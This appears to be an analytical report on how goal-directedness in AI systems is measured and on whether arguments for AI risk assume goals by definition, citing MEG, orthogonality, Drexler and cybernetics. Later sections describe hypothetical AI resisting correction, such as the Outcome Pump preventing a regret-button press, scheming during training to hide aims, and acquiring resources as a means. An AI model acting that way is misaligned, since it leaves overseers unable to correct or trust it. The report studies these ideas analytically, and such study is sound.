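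"Measuring Goal-Directedness" reports tests of maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG) in CliffWorld, a simulated grid of 4 by 10 squares in which an agent has to reach a goal without being blown off a cliff by the wind. The MEG score fell toward zero as the agent's moves became more random. In a second experiment, the goal was enlarged from one square to as many as four in each direction. The score for the true goal fell even though the agent still acted optimally, because more policies now did well and reaching the goal was therefore weaker evidence that the agent was pursuing it. The score stayed high when the utility function was instead chosen to fit the agent's behavior, because the agent always went to the nearest goal squares and a narrower goal described that behavior better than the real one.

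A mouse that always runs away from the cheese also has a MEG score of 0.69 for the goal of getting it, since its failures are just as unlikely to be accidental. MacDermott and colleagues note that a minus sign would fix this, but leave it out for simplicity. They also prove that if a system can affect a distant outcome only through some earlier state, its MEG score for the earlier state will be at least as high as its score for the outcome. An agent with a goal for next week must therefore also seem to have one for tomorrow, and MEG can't distinguish the means from the end, though the experiment with the cheese can.

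The score also depends heavily on which variables the observer considers. Any system that never acts at random gets the highest possible score for the goal of doing exactly what it does. The paper therefore argues that measuring a language model's goal-directedness toward its own text would be uninformative.

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, argue that no such measure can be objective. They imagine the mouse in a maze without cheese, where searching for cheese looks the same as wandering. MEG gives this mouse a score of zero because it can't affect whether it gets cheese. This isn't a serious problem for MEG, because MacDermott and colleagues describe the score as measuring evidence of goal-directedness, and the mouse's behavior in this maze provides none.

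Their objection that behavior doesn't settle the details of a goal is stronger. A tennis player may want to win, or to win by a certain margin, and a mouse may want this piece of cheese, any cheese or a full stomach. An observer can separate the mouse's possible goals by trying other mazes and other foods, but only after thinking of the alternatives. A goal can always be made more specific, so no list of experiments will settle every detail.

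### Frames of reference

Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025), in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, make a broader claim. They argue that whether a system has agency always depends on a *reference frame*, which is a set of four choices by the observer:

- where the system ends and its surroundings begin
- which causal variables determine whether the system is the source of its own actions
- what makes a goal meaningful, as opposed to a rock's "goal" of rolling downhill
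- which changes in behavior count as adapting

The boundary between a system and its surroundings is often unclear. A stick, for example, is part of the person holding it for some purposes and part of the surroundings for others. It can also be unclear whether a system adapts. A system with a fixed rule does different things in different situations, which is adaptation if any change in output counts, but not if the rule itself has to change.

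The argument is philosophical, and Abel and colleagues leave a formal proof to later work. They argue convincingly that an observer has to make these choices, but less convincingly that the choices are arbitrary. Whether a passenger is moving depends on whether someone measures his speed relative to the car or to the road, but everyone who makes the same choice should get the same answer. Similarly, the mouse either changes direction when the experimenter moves the cheese or it doesn't. The paper leaves open how to choose a good frame, but suggests comparing frames by how well they predict and explain.

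In *Formalising the intentional stance 2*, McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2025) consider only a system's inputs and outputs, and pair the system with an imagined environment and a condition for success. They prove that a system is the unique best performer for some such pairing if and only if it never acts at random. An observer can therefore describe any such system, however simple, as perfectly rational, which limits what a system's outside behavior can show about whether it has goals.

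A system that sometimes randomizes can't be uniquely best, since a gamble between two policies can only be best if both are equally good. There are exceptions if the comparison includes only limited systems. For example, a driver who can't remember which exits he has passed may do best by choosing at random whether to turn off.

Orseau and colleagues try to separate agents from non-agents, but McGregor and colleagues doubt that observers can do this, even in principle. Their theorem shows that finding a goal that perfectly fits a system's behavior is no evidence that the system is an agent. It doesn't prove that the separation is impossible, because an observer who penalizes complicated goals can still prefer to describe the system as a device, even when some goal fits perfectly.

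### The verdicts on a thermostat

The table applies these tests to a thermostat set to 20°C. Flint and MacDermott don't classify thermostats themselves, so the verdicts for their tests come from applying their definitions.

| Test | What the observer supplies | Verdict on the thermostat |
|---|---|---|
| Flint | System, basin, target, disturbances | With the heater and the room, an optimizing system |
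| Orseau and colleagues | Possible goals and devices, and their weights | Borderline |
| Kenton and colleagues | Causal variables, and which are mechanisms | Not an agent alone, but an agent together with its designers |
| MacDermott and colleagues | Decisions, outcomes, possible utility functions | Highest score, in a simple model |
| McGregor and colleagues | An environment and a success condition | Perfectly rational for some goal |

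A room with a thermostat set to 20°C returns to about that temperature after someone opens a window, if the heater is strong enough and the weather isn't too hot, so the room, heater and thermostat together fit Flint's definition. Orseau and colleagues describe the thermostat as "on the knife edge", because the rule "heat the room when it is too cold" and the goal "keep the room near the set temperature" are about equally simple.

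If someone converted the heater into a cooler, the thermostat would keep switching it on in a cold room, so Kenton and colleagues don't count the thermostat alone as an agent. They do count the thermostat together with its design process, because its designers would have built it differently if they had known about the change. They treat most trained AI policies the same way. A policy is frozen after training and generally can't adapt to a change in what its actions do, but the training process would have produced a different policy.

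Measuring a thermostat's MEG requires a model of the room. Suppose that the room is equally likely to be at 15°C or 25°C, and that it warms by five degrees with the heating on and cools by five with it off. A working thermostat always brings the room to 20°C, so it scores 0.69 for that goal, like the perfect mouse. A broken thermostat that is always on reaches 20°C only half the time, no more often than if a coin toss controlled the heating, so it scores zero for the same goal. But if the observer can choose any utility function over temperatures, the broken thermostat also scores 0.69, because always heating is optimal for a utility function that favours higher temperatures.

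Suppose an electrician crosses the wires, so that the "on" signal turns the heating off and the "off" signal turns it on. The working thermostat now misses 20°C every time, but it still scores 0.69 for the goal of reaching that temperature because MEG is symmetric. This makes the causal test more useful for finding out whether a system would correct its own failures.

### Counterfactual claims and held orderings

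Flint's test supports claims about what a system would do if something pushed it off course, and the causal test supports claims about what it would do if its actions had different effects. These claims are justified only for changes the observer has tried or can model reliably. The scores of Orseau and MacDermott depend on how a system behaves in the conditions the observer considers, so a goal that fits well there may fit badly elsewhere. Two nearly identical policies can get very different MEG scores if they differ in their first move and so end up in different places. MacDermott and colleagues suggest applying MEG to behavior under experimental changes, which might help, but they leave this to future work.

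Some newer tests of AI systems also use disturbances. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a survey of ways to measure agents, describes a test by Chiappetta and Mahari that grades systems on whether they keep a stable goal when their instructions are ambiguous or someone tries to redirect them. The lowest grade is for systems with "no goal representation", but steady behavior under pressure isn't direct evidence that a system represents a goal.

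None of these tests alone shows that a system holds a preference ordering. The causal test comes closest, because a system that adapts to many changes must be sensitive to where its actions lead. But a mouse could pass the ice and cheese experiments by following a list of four instructions, one for each combination of ice (normal or reversed) and cheese location (mostly left or mostly right). Nothing in the list would rank getting the cheese above missing it. Such a list becomes less plausible as the experimenter tries more varied changes, so adapting to many of them is good evidence of a preference ordering, though not proof.

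An observer has to look inside a system to find a preference ordering it holds, as the structural definition of an optimizer requires. Biehl and Virgo do this in *Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs* (2022) by checking whether a system's internal states change as a rational agent's beliefs would and whether the system acts optimally on those beliefs. But the observer supplies the decision problem, including the goal, so a match shows only that the system is consistent with having that goal. Other researchers have trained classifiers to recognize goal-directedness from a network's internal activity. Rajcic and Søgaard object that this depends on what the internal states mean and on already having good examples of goal-directed systems.

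Flint's idea of retargetability suggests a more direct experiment. If changing a few bits in the robot's memory makes it take the ball somewhere else just as skillfully, those bits probably represent its destination. But turning a thermostat's dial has a similar effect, and a simple thermostat stores only the temperature at which it switches. To show that the robot stores a preference ordering, an experimenter would also have to block its preferred destination and find something inside it that determines its second choice.

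## Whether the definition makes goal-directedness true by stipulation

Finding out whether a system holds a preference ordering takes experiments, and often a look inside the system. Some critics think that people who warn about AI have avoided this work by putting the ordering into the definition of intelligence. Their charge is easiest to assess as a short argument:

1. People will build highly intelligent systems.
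2. Intelligence is the power to steer events toward the outcomes one prefers.
3. Therefore, people will build systems that steer events toward the outcomes those systems prefer.

The argument looks valid, but the meaning of "intelligent" can change partway through. Suppose a company builds a program that diagnoses illnesses better than any doctor. Most people would call it highly intelligent, meaning that it is very good at a difficult task. The program is good evidence that people will build systems that are highly intelligent in this everyday sense. But anyone making the argument would still have to show that this kind of intelligence involves steering, because a program might diagnose superbly without preferring any outcome to any other.

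If "intelligent" has Yudkowsky's sense instead, nobody has to show that intelligence involves steering, because it does by definition. But then the program isn't evidence of what people will build unless someone shows that it steers toward outcomes of its own. Calling the program intelligent because of its diagnoses and then crediting it with preferences because it is intelligent equivocates between the two senses. A *stipulative definition* decides how a word will be used, and it can't give the program preferences.

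MIRI doesn't openly use the definition to argue that very capable systems will be goal-directed, and it gives a separate argument for that conclusion. Critics worry that the definition makes the conclusion seem to need less support than it does.

### The 2012 dispute over a name

In 2012, commenters on LessWrong, an online forum where many of Yudkowsky's readers discuss AI, argued about whether to replace "artificial intelligence" with "really powerful optimization process", the name he had preferred in 2004. Supporters of the change wanted a name with fewer muddled associations. One critic said this assumed the conclusion, and compared it to complaining, in a debate about whether the Moon is made of Gouda, that the word "Moon" is too vague and proposing "Giant Heavenly Gouda Ball" instead.

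One defender replied that introducing the idea of a Gouda Moon assumes nothing about the real Moon. Another granted that a name can make people take a hypothesis more seriously than the evidence warrants, but thought that "artificial intelligence" was worse in this respect because it leads people to expect something humanlike. The critic answered that people and machines demonstrably solve problems in different ways, so the word "artificial" marks a real difference. To an outsider, the new name would look like a sneaky attempt to shift the burden of proof.

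Both sides have a point. A name asserts nothing, but it can affect which claims people ask each other to prove.

Another critic gave an example of how the name misleads. A program can improve an airplane wing by running a simulator an enormous number of times. A machine that improves real wings would need a model of the world, a way to connect its representation of a wing with actual wings, and some means of building them. Because both "optimize a wing", it is easy to slide from the first to the second.

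The same critic attacked a description that a defender had used in passing, "a process that modifies its environment to more effectively achieve a pre-determined result". The critic wrote that this fits the AI people fear but hardly anything people normally call intelligent. Evolution has no result in mind, the ancient Egyptians couldn't have named the result that humanity was working toward, and programs that design circuits don't act on their environment. The critic suggested calling such a process "scary AI" and agreeing that scary AI is scary by definition. The defender replied that he had never offered the phrase as a definition of intelligence. He used "optimizer" because it also covers things that aren't scary, and some that may not be intelligent.

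The critic also imagined an agent that pursues some aims but wants to leave the world roughly as it would have been without the agent. If the agent became more intelligent, it would find ways to achieve those aims with less disturbance, so its effect on the world would shrink. This is a good objection to judging intelligence by the size of its effects, but not to Yudkowsky's measure. In the agent's own preference ordering, achieving its aims without disturbing anything else is a very small target, so hitting it scores many bits.

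### General and instrumental intelligence

The philosophers Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, found a different ambiguity. They reconstruct the standard argument for AI risk as follows:

1. Superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect, and it would be out of human control.
2. Any level of intelligence can go with any goals.
3. Therefore, superintelligent AI poses an existential risk for humanity.

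Bostrom's *orthogonality thesis* is the claim that intelligence and goals can vary independently. Müller and Cannon criticize how he defines intelligence. In *Superintelligence* (2014), he describes a superintelligence as an intellect that greatly exceeds human performance "in virtually all domains of interest". In the 2012 paper that introduced the thesis, he takes intelligence to be roughly the capacity for instrumental reasoning, or finding good ways to reach whatever goals one has. Müller and Cannon call these *general* and *instrumental* intelligence. They think that superintelligent AI would escape human control if it had general intelligence, and that any goal can go with instrumental intelligence. On their reading, both premises are true but don't support the conclusion, because each is about a different kind of intelligence.

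Müller and Cannon try to repair the argument by using general intelligence throughout. But people can reflect on their goals. If parents raised a child to care only about counting grains of sand, the child could grow up, ask whether this was worth doing, and stop. An intellect far better than ours in virtually every domain should be able to do the same, so we can't assume it would keep whatever goal it started with.

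Müller and Cannon argue that using instrumental intelligence throughout doesn't work either. AlphaGo is already superhuman at finding winning moves, but it isn't dangerous, because it has no information about anything beyond the board. The AI researcher Steve Omohundro imagined a chess computer that becomes dangerous after it realizes that it would win more reliably with more computing power and no people to interfere. Müller and Cannon ask how a purely instrumental system would come to look beyond the game. If it could, they see no reason why it would stop before asking whether winning matters. Defenders of the standard argument expect a vastly improved AlphaGo to think "I cannot win at Go if I am turned off" but never "Some things are more important than me winning at Go", a distinction Müller and Cannon find arbitrary.

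Müller and Cannon worry that a superintelligence might have preferences and then give them up. This is not quite the worry about stipulation, which is that the diagnostic program might have no preferences at all.

### Häggström's reply

In *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, Häggström (2021) denies that there are two kinds of intelligence. He can't think of any aspect of intelligence that wouldn't serve some goal. Until someone produces a clear example, he thinks it makes sense to treat all intelligence as instrumental.

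He separates *final goals*, which an agent pursues for their own sake, from *instrumental goals*, which it pursues as steps toward a final goal. A superintelligent AI would constantly reflect on its instrumental goals. This distinction weakens one of Müller and Cannon's illustrations, a general who decides to lose a battle to win the war, because she revises her means but still wants to win the war.

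An AI could reflect on its final goal too, but Häggström thinks it would rarely change that goal. Suppose an AI that wants to make as many paperclips as possible wonders whether it should preserve ecosystems instead. It needs a standard for comparing the two goals, and until it switches, that standard is the number of paperclips. Switching would almost always mean fewer paperclips, so it keeps its original goal.

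This also gives him a reason for the distinction that Müller and Cannon find arbitrary. A more intelligent mind is less likely to believe that the Moon is made of green cheese, because the claim is false. One thought the improved AlphaGo supposedly cannot have is that killing all humans has negative utility, everything else being equal. If the AI cares only about winning at Go, and the number of wins stays the same, killing everyone has zero utility for it. The AI can understand the thought and reject it as false.

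Häggström allows exceptions. For example, a more powerful AI might threaten to destroy every paperclip in sight unless the paperclip maximizer rewrites its goal, and promise to make 10¹⁷ paperclips if it complies. The maximizer would probably give up its goal because doing so would lead to more paperclips.

Häggström relies on definition at a different point in his argument. The biologist Patrik Lindenfors asked him why such an intelligent AI couldn't recognize that another goal was worthier. Häggström answered that if it did so and switched, its goal had all along been to make paperclips until it came across something worthier, not simply to maximize them. But he can say this about any change of goal, so no behavior could show that an AI had abandoned its final goal. His answer therefore gives us no reason to expect a real AI to keep making paperclips. To predict that, we would need to know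 beforehand which of the two goals it had.

He does something similar with the suggestion that an AI might revise its goals but not act on the new ones. He rules this out because, in AI, a goal is by definition what a system acts to achieve. A goal in this sense is an attributed ordering, which an observer infers from behavior. But the paperclip AI that refuses to switch goals has to use its current goal to evaluate the change, so that goal is a held ordering. His argument for stability works only for a system that has a goal in this stronger sense and uses it to judge proposed changes to itself.

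Häggström admits that his answer to Lindenfors is a little circular, because it assumes that stable final goals of this kind are possible. Such goals might be impossible if three disputed philosophical claims are all true: there are objective moral truths, any sufficiently intelligent agent can discover them, and discovering them would make it act on them. He calls this combination the "Moral Realism Tall Order". He doubts it but gives it some probability, which lowers his estimate of the risk, but not to zero. Even if all three claims are true, humanity might not be saved, because the true morality could require a superintelligence to convert human brains into something that feels more pleasure.

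Häggström has the stronger argument about reflection. The fact that people revise their goals shows only that intelligent agents can do so, and the orthogonality thesis says only that a system could in principle combine almost any level of intelligence with almost any goal. But that is a weak claim. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that writers on AI risk defend this possibility and then rely on a stronger claim, which exaggerates the chance of hostile AI. For example, Bostrom points out that an artificial mind need not resent free-riders or care about its reputation, as members of a social species do. That is a good reason not to assume that AI will be benevolent, but it doesn't show what an AI is likely to want.

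Häggström's story does not show that an AI will have goals, because he gives his AI a final goal at the start.

### Intelligent systems that are not agents

In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), K. Eric Drexler argues that this starting point already assumes too much. He traces the rational agent back to idealized models of human decision-making, from which researchers removed human values and limitations but kept the mind's job of guiding an agent's decisions. They then assumed that advanced AI would fill this "mind-shaped slot". Bostrom warns against anthropomorphism because human minds are a tiny cluster in the space of possible minds, and Drexler replies that minds are themselves a tiny cluster in the space of possible intelligent systems.

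Drexler argues that engineers don't work under the same constraints as evolution. An animal has to exist continuously, learn general life skills and pursue goals in the world, or it dies. Software doesn't have to do any of this. A developer can start a program when there is a task, take the result and shut the program down. Drexler imagines a coordinated pool of such programs that could do theoretical physics and biomedical research, and design spacecraft and new AI systems. He sees no fundamental difference between these tasks and translation or driving, which existing programs do without anybody regarding them as minds.

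Drexler also responds to people who infer a utility function from von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem, as Yudkowsky and Soares do for minds that pursue outcomes efficiently. He points out that the theorem's conditions are very easy to satisfy. An agent satisfies them if it never does anything, if it values all outcomes equally, or if it acts only once and so has no chance to contradict itself.

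Yudkowsky and Soares's illustration of inefficiency helps to show why. In Aesop's fable, a fox leaps for some grapes, can't reach them and decides that they are sour. The supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* adds a rabbit who can jump higher and would fetch the grapes for a tiny fee. If the fox refuses, he has either wasted his energy on the leap or passed up grapes that he wanted. But he has to make two decisions about the same grapes before anyone can show that he was inefficient. A program that translates one sentence and keeps no record of it never faces a second decision, however much it knows about language. An observer can call the program rational without learning anything about what it wants.

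One of Drexler's examples resembles the drive to the airport. A car takes a passenger to a destination she selects, and it steers using superintelligent predictions of what people would approve of. Measured by her preference ordering, the drive could score as many bits as the friend's. But she supplied the destination, and most of the intelligence went into the predictions.

He also disputes that greater optimization power always means greater danger. Engineers who optimize a vehicle for one job make it worse at others, which is why a race car can't carry a busload of passengers. Similarly, an efficient translation program won't be able to plan a route, because its developers won't add an ability it doesn't need. This holds only if the task is limited in space, time and scope, and the developers penalize the use of resources and unwanted side effects. If the objective is open-ended, stronger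 optimization can be as dangerous as Yudkowsky fears, and the number of bits doesn't distinguish the two cases.

Drexler allows that people could assemble an agent from the AI services he describes, and he considers it a real concern that agent-like behavior might emerge unintentionally. He also accepts that there are persuasive arguments that systems will tend toward a rational, mind-like form, but he asks how many possible systems would do so. He shows convincingly that intelligence doesn't imply agency, but whether people will be content with limited services depends on what they find useful and profitable.

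### The definition as a choice of subject

The best defense of the definition is that Yudkowsky uses it to pick out the machines that would matter, not to prove anything about them. In *Optimization*, he writes that the notion of a powerful optimization process is "necessary and sufficient" for discussing an AI that could harm or benefit humanity on a global scale. It is sufficient because a machine that could break into computers across the internet, build molecular machinery and wipe out humanity would be just as dangerous if we denied that it was really intelligent. It is also necessary, since an AI that can barely steer the future can't do much good or harm.

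There is nothing wrong with stipulating a definition like this. Meteorologists define a hurricane as a tropical storm with sustained winds of at least 74 miles per hour, and they don't assume their conclusion when they warn that hurricanes destroy houses. Their reasoning would be flawed only if they counted every dark cloud as a hurricane because the word can loosely mean bad weather.

Yudkowsky and Soares write in their supplement that "words are just words", and they don't mind if readers define intelligence differently in other contexts. For their own argument, they want readers to take "artificial intelligence" to mean "artificial prediction and steering", not artificial book smarts, consciousness or humanlikeness. A reader can therefore call the diagnostic program intelligent and restate the argument in terms of steering. The restated argument has to begin with the claim that people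 will build systems that are extremely good at steering events, and the program's diagnoses are at best indirect evidence for that.

So the charge fails against the definition but succeeds against anyone who offers good diagnoses, translations or exam results as direct proof of steering.

Yudkowsky's word "necessary" is harder to defend, though, because he refers to an AI's ability to steer toward outcomes high in "its preference ordering". A program that designed weapons for anyone who asked could do enormous harm without ranking any outcomes itself, because its users would supply the ranking. Müller and Cannon reject the standard argument but similarly conclude that highly capable instrumental AI could cause very significant damage if people design it or use it badly.

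### Whether good prediction takes steering

The diagnostic program seems only to predict. If an argument by Yudkowsky and Soares is right, its success is still evidence of steering. Their argument is a claim about how prediction works, so it could turn out to be false.

Yudkowsky and Soares argue that superhumanly good prediction requires steering. Predicting the physical world sometimes requires discovering new laws of physics, which means designing and running experiments. An experimenter who realizes halfway through building her apparatus that she needs stronger magnets has to change her plan. Even thinking takes some steering, because a thinker has to choose which thoughts to pursue and in what order. So although prediction and steering are separable on paper, Yudkowsky and Soares don't expect real AI systems to have a module for each, and they don't think people can build a trustworthy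 superintelligence that only predicts.

The argument is strongest for questions that nobody has answered yet. A program trained on millions of medical records could recognize known diseases from patterns in those records. With a new disease, it might have to propose a test and use the result to choose the next one, which is steering in an ordinary sense.

But a predictor can benefit from steering that somebody else has done. In Drexler's examples, a trained predictor is a fixed function from questions to answers. The doctors and scientists who produced the records did the experiments, and the developers did the training. The supplement itself gives the example of the stock market, which predicts short-term share prices far better than any individual can, because people get rich by correcting wrong prices. Each trader steers toward a profit, but this doesn't give the market as a whole a goal.

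The choice of what to think about next is harder to hand over, since it happens inside the predictor. To make this choice, a program needs to rank lines of thought by how likely they are to produce a good answer, but it doesn't need to rank what happens to the patient afterward. A program that became extremely good at managing its own thinking might start to form preferences about things outside it, such as the computers that would let it think for longer. Whether this would happen depends on how such programs develop, and can't be inferred just from a program's need to direct its own thinking.

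Yudkowsky and Soares also observe in a footnote that people can be taught to drive no matter where they want to go. An AI could likewise be superb at investigating and still take each question from whoever asks. Yudkowsky and Soares make a good case that very strong predictors will contain a lot of skill at steering, but a much weaker case that this skill will come with a goal of its own.

### The dispute over purposeful machines

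Philosophers and scientists had a similar dispute in the early days of *cybernetics*, the study of control and feedback in machines and living things. In *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology*, Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow (1943) wanted to restore the concept of purpose to science. Many scientists had abandoned it because it seemed to require that a future event cause a present one. They called active behavior purposeful if it "may be interpreted as directed to the attainment of a goal", and defined a goal as a final condition in which an object reaches a definite relation in space or time to something else.

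Rosenblueth and colleagues didn't want to count every machine as purposeful. Engineers design a roulette wheel to be purposeless. A clock has a purpose for its designer, but its hands don't move toward any final position. Someone can use a gun for a purpose or fire it at random. By contrast, Rosenblueth's group called machines such as a target-seeking torpedo "intrinsically" purposeful.

The torpedo works by *negative feedback*, which means that its distance from the goal controls how it corrects its course. If the corrections are too strong, such a machine overshoots, turns back too sharply and swings more and more widely until it misses. Rosenblueth and colleagues noticed that when patients with damage to the cerebellum, a part of the brain, lift a glass of water, the hand similarly swings further as it nears the mouth, and the water spills. They suggested that the cerebellum's main function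 is to control this feedback, so their account of purpose led to a testable hypothesis.

Taylor (1950), in *Comments on a Mechanistic Conception of Purposefulness*, thought that Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow's definitions were too broad. They had defined behavior as any change in an object with respect to its surroundings. Taylor noted that even a still object would then exhibit behavior whenever things moved around it. Their definition of purposeful behavior, as behavior that "may be interpreted" as directed to a goal, is looser still. A clockwork toy car runs under its own power and ends up against a wall, so an observer may interpret the wall as its goal. Taylor doubted that anyone could identify the goal of an inanimate thing without implicitly bringing in human purposes. Hanson later raised a similar difficulty with Yudkowsky.

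*Philosophy of Science* (1950) printed Taylor's criticism, a reply and his rejoinder in a single issue. In the reply, *Purposeful and Non-Purposeful Behavior*, Rosenblueth and Wiener complained that Taylor emphatically objected to almost everything in their earlier paper. In his rejoinder, Taylor explained purpose in terms of desires and beliefs. He used "belief" broadly enough that a man whose chair collapses under him had believed it would hold him, even if he had never thought about the chair.

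Taylor was right about the wording, and Rosenblueth and colleagues had already conceded much of this in 1943, when they called their definition "relatively vague, and hence operationally largely meaningless". But they also gave a narrower definition, which reserved the word "teleological" for purposeful behavior controlled by negative feedback while it is going on. The toy car doesn't meet this definition, because the wall doesn't affect its course until the car reaches it. The torpedo does, which anyone can check by moving the target and seeing whether the torpedo changes course to follow it.

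The narrower definition is precise because it includes so little. Calling a torpedo teleological in this sense means only that it corrects its errors. That is enough to make it dangerous to a ship, but it doesn't imply that the torpedo would resist a crew who came to disarm it. Anyone who expects resistance is using the everyday idea of purpose, in which a person who wants something usually also minds being stopped.

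### What the measure leaves open

By definition, a score for optimization power needs a preference ordering, but the ordering doesn't have to be the system's own. For instance, a hospital that uses a diagnostic program ranks correct diagnoses above wrong ones. If the program gets a thousand difficult cases right, it scores many bits of optimization power by the hospital's ordering.

Those bits don't show that the program has the hospital's ordering, even if its developers trained it to make few errors. It may turn symptoms into diagnoses without internally ranking a correct answer above a wrong one.

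Even if the program does hold the ordering, it might not keep it. Another round of training could replace the ordering, or the program could rank diagnoses differently when a patient words his complaint in an unusual way. Häggström's argument that an agent will protect its goal applies only if the program can foresee such changes, can influence them, and judges them by its present ordering.

Even a stable ordering may cover only the task at hand. The program could always prefer the correct diagnosis for the patient in front of it and be indifferent to whether there is another patient. Switching it off between patients would then not lead to an outcome it ranks lower. It would have a reason to prevent this only if it ranked whole futures, for instance by how many correct diagnoses they contain. Both versions could give the same answers in all thousand cases and so get the same score.

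## What the risk argument needs from the ordering

An observer can describe a diagnostic program as preferring correct diagnoses even if nothing inside the program ranks diagnoses. If observers supplied every AI system's ordering in this way, the strength of the argument for AI risk would depend on how well those orderings described the systems.

Suppose a program controls the gates of a dam, and an engineer says that it prefers the water in the reservoir to stand as close as possible to 40 meters. Her description could meet any of four conditions, each of which includes the ones before it:

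1. The ordering fits past behavior. Last year's log shows the program choosing gate settings that kept the water near 40 meters.
2. The ordering predicts behavior in familiar conditions. She can forecast what the program will do next spring if the weather is normal.
3. The ordering predicts behavior under disturbance and in new conditions. If a gate jams, the program opens another one, and if the town adds a canal, the program uses it to keep the water near 40 meters.
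4. Something inside the system represents the ordering and selects its actions. The program forecasts the water level for each gate setting and picks the setting whose level it ranks highest.

An internal ranking alone isn't enough to meet the last condition. If the program's forecasts are poor, it may rank 40 meters highest and still flood the valley, so the engineer's description can't be used to predict what it does.

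These differences matter for three claims in the argument for AI risk: that a powerful system aimed at a badly specified target will do harm, that a system will acquire resources as a means to whatever it is aiming at, and that it will resist people who try to correct it. The four conditions, and the sorting of these claims by the weakest condition each one needs, are this report's own analysis.

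### Harm without desires

The argument that a badly specified target can cause harm requires only an ordering that predicts behavior in familiar conditions. Suppose silt has clogged the dam's gauge, so it reads 5 meters too low. The program keeps the reading at 40 meters, so the water stands at 45 and floods the farms upstream. An engineer who knows about the silt can predict this in ordinary conditions without knowing whether the program ranks water levels or just looks up gate settings in a table. If the danger lies in conditions that nobody has seen, such as a system's first use of a new ability, the ordering has to predict behavior in those conditions too.

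Yudkowsky imagined a more dramatic case in *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* (2007). The *Outcome Pump*, a device with no feelings or desires, contains a tiny time machine that resets time unless a specified outcome occurs. A user who specifies heads and then tosses a coin will see heads. The user can also make a reset more or less likely depending on the outcome. In the story, the user is in a wheelchair and his mother is trapped in a burning building. The pump doesn't understand English, so he identifies her with a photograph and makes a reset less likely the farther she gets from the center of the building. The gas main explodes and throws her body high into the air.

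More optimization power makes such a mistake worse. Suppose there are 1,024 equally likely futures. In 960 of them the mother stays inside, in 63 firefighters carry her out to the street, and in one the explosion throws her over the rooftops. A pump that steered to any of the 64 futures in which she gets out would exert 4 bits of optimization power and save her 63 times out of 64. A pump that steered only to the future in which she ends up farthest away would exert 10 bits and kill her every time. The son's ordering and the pump's both place the street above the building, and they conflict only at an extreme that a weak pump would almost never reach.

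If the user rules out explosions, his mother could still fall from a second-story window and break her neck. He wants her alive, healthy and not traumatized, and he would accept the death of the family dog to save her. Yudkowsky concludes that "There is no safe wish smaller than an entire human morality."

In 2024, he added a note that the example isn't about an AI and doesn't imply that an AI would fail to understand human values. It is about how complicated those values are, which affects how much people would have to make a superintelligence want. So the story shows that a bad target can do harm even if the machine has no desires, but not that developers will specify their targets badly.

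The pump comes close to holding an ordering, because it stores the user's ranking of distances and resets time according to it. A simpler version could use a yes-or-no condition, such as whether the mother is outside, and would have only a switching point, like a thermostat. If no rescuers are nearby, her most likely way out may be a fall, so this version could kill her without ranking anything.

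### The asteroid and the tiger

Some dangers are much easier to stop than others because they don't counter attempts to stop them. In 2008, Yudkowsky compared an asteroid with a tiger. An asteroid on course for Earth could do enormous damage, but with enough warning, people can deflect it in many ways, and a can of black paint would work as well as a nuclear weapon. The asteroid won't send out interceptors or paint its other side to get back on course. A tiger, however, follows a man who runs away and waits below if he climbs a tree.

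An observer could say that the asteroid prefers to hit Earth. This fits its path so far and predicts the rest, unless someone deflects it. Saying that the tiger wants to eat the man still predicts what the tiger will do after the man runs, dodges or hides.

Active opposition makes defenses less reliable. Suppose people have three independent defenses, each with an even chance of working. An asteroid will get past all three one time in eight, but an opponent that adjusts to the defenses may find a weakness they share and get past them far more often.

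But the tiger has no defense against an armored tank or poisoned meat. Similarly, Deep Blue's search covered only the chessboard, so Kasparov could have beaten it by kicking the computer off the table. Seeing a system overcome one kind of interference is therefore weak evidence that it will overcome another.

### Resistance to correction

A system can resist correction without holding a preference ordering. Bacteria become resistant to antibiotics through natural selection, in which nothing represents a goal. A doctor who has seen this happen can predict that it will happen again with a new drug. She needs an ordering that predicts what happens when the disturbance is an attempt at correction.

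The Outcome Pump resists correction too. It has an Emergency Regret Button, and every outcome in which the user presses it has a reset probability of nearly 1. This is supposed to stop the pump from doing anything he would regret enough to press the button. But after the explosion, as he reaches for the button, a burning beam falls and crushes him. The pump prevents the correction because its designers put the button into the ranking of outcomes, not because it has a desire to survive. Without that rule, the ranking wouldn't depend on whether he pressed the button.

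Predicting resistance before anyone has tried to correct the system requires more assumptions. The engineer may have seen the dam program work around a jammed gate, but she can't infer from this what it will do if she tries to change its target from 40 meters to 35. Like the diagnostic program, it has a reason to keep her away from the controls only if it ranks whole futures. It must also foresee the change and judge it by its present ordering, so it must itself hold that ordering.

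The same is true of *scheming*, in which an AI behaves well during training to hide aims it means to pursue later. Until it acts on those aims, a schemer can have the same record as an honest system. Anyone who expects scheming therefore needs a reason beyond the system's behavior so far to think it has a hidden ordering.

### Resources as a means

Instrumental convergence concerns things an agent gets now and uses later, so it requires an ordering that governs the agent's choices across situations.

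Suppose heavy rain is forecast for 100 days, and with its present equipment the dam program can keep the water near 40 meters on only half of them. Installing pumps would take 10 days, on which the program would certainly fail, but it would then succeed on 90 percent of the remaining 90 days. If the program ranks whole seasons by the number of good days, it will order the pumps, because 81 good days are better than 50. If it ranks only the coming day's outcomes, it will never order them, because it has no chance of success on a day of installation and an even chance on an ordinary day.

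If a preference ordering predicts only familiar behavior, the engineer can't use it to predict that the program will buy pumps, which it has never done before. She needs an ordering that still holds in new conditions, but the program doesn't have to represent that ordering. Ivy climbs toward light without ranking anything, and a gardener who says it wants light can predict where it will grow after he moves the trellis.

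Thorstad (2024), in *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, separates two claims in Bostrom's account of instrumental convergence. *Goal Realization* is the claim that certain things would help an agent achieve a wide range of final goals. *Goal Pursuit* is the claim that a wide range of intelligent agents are likely to pursue those things. For example, money would help Thorstad achieve many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values fairness, the rule of law and other people's welfare. The argument for AI risk needs a stronger claim than either, which he calls *Catastrophic Goal Pursuit*. It says that agents will pursue such things so far that, if they succeed, humanity permanently loses power.

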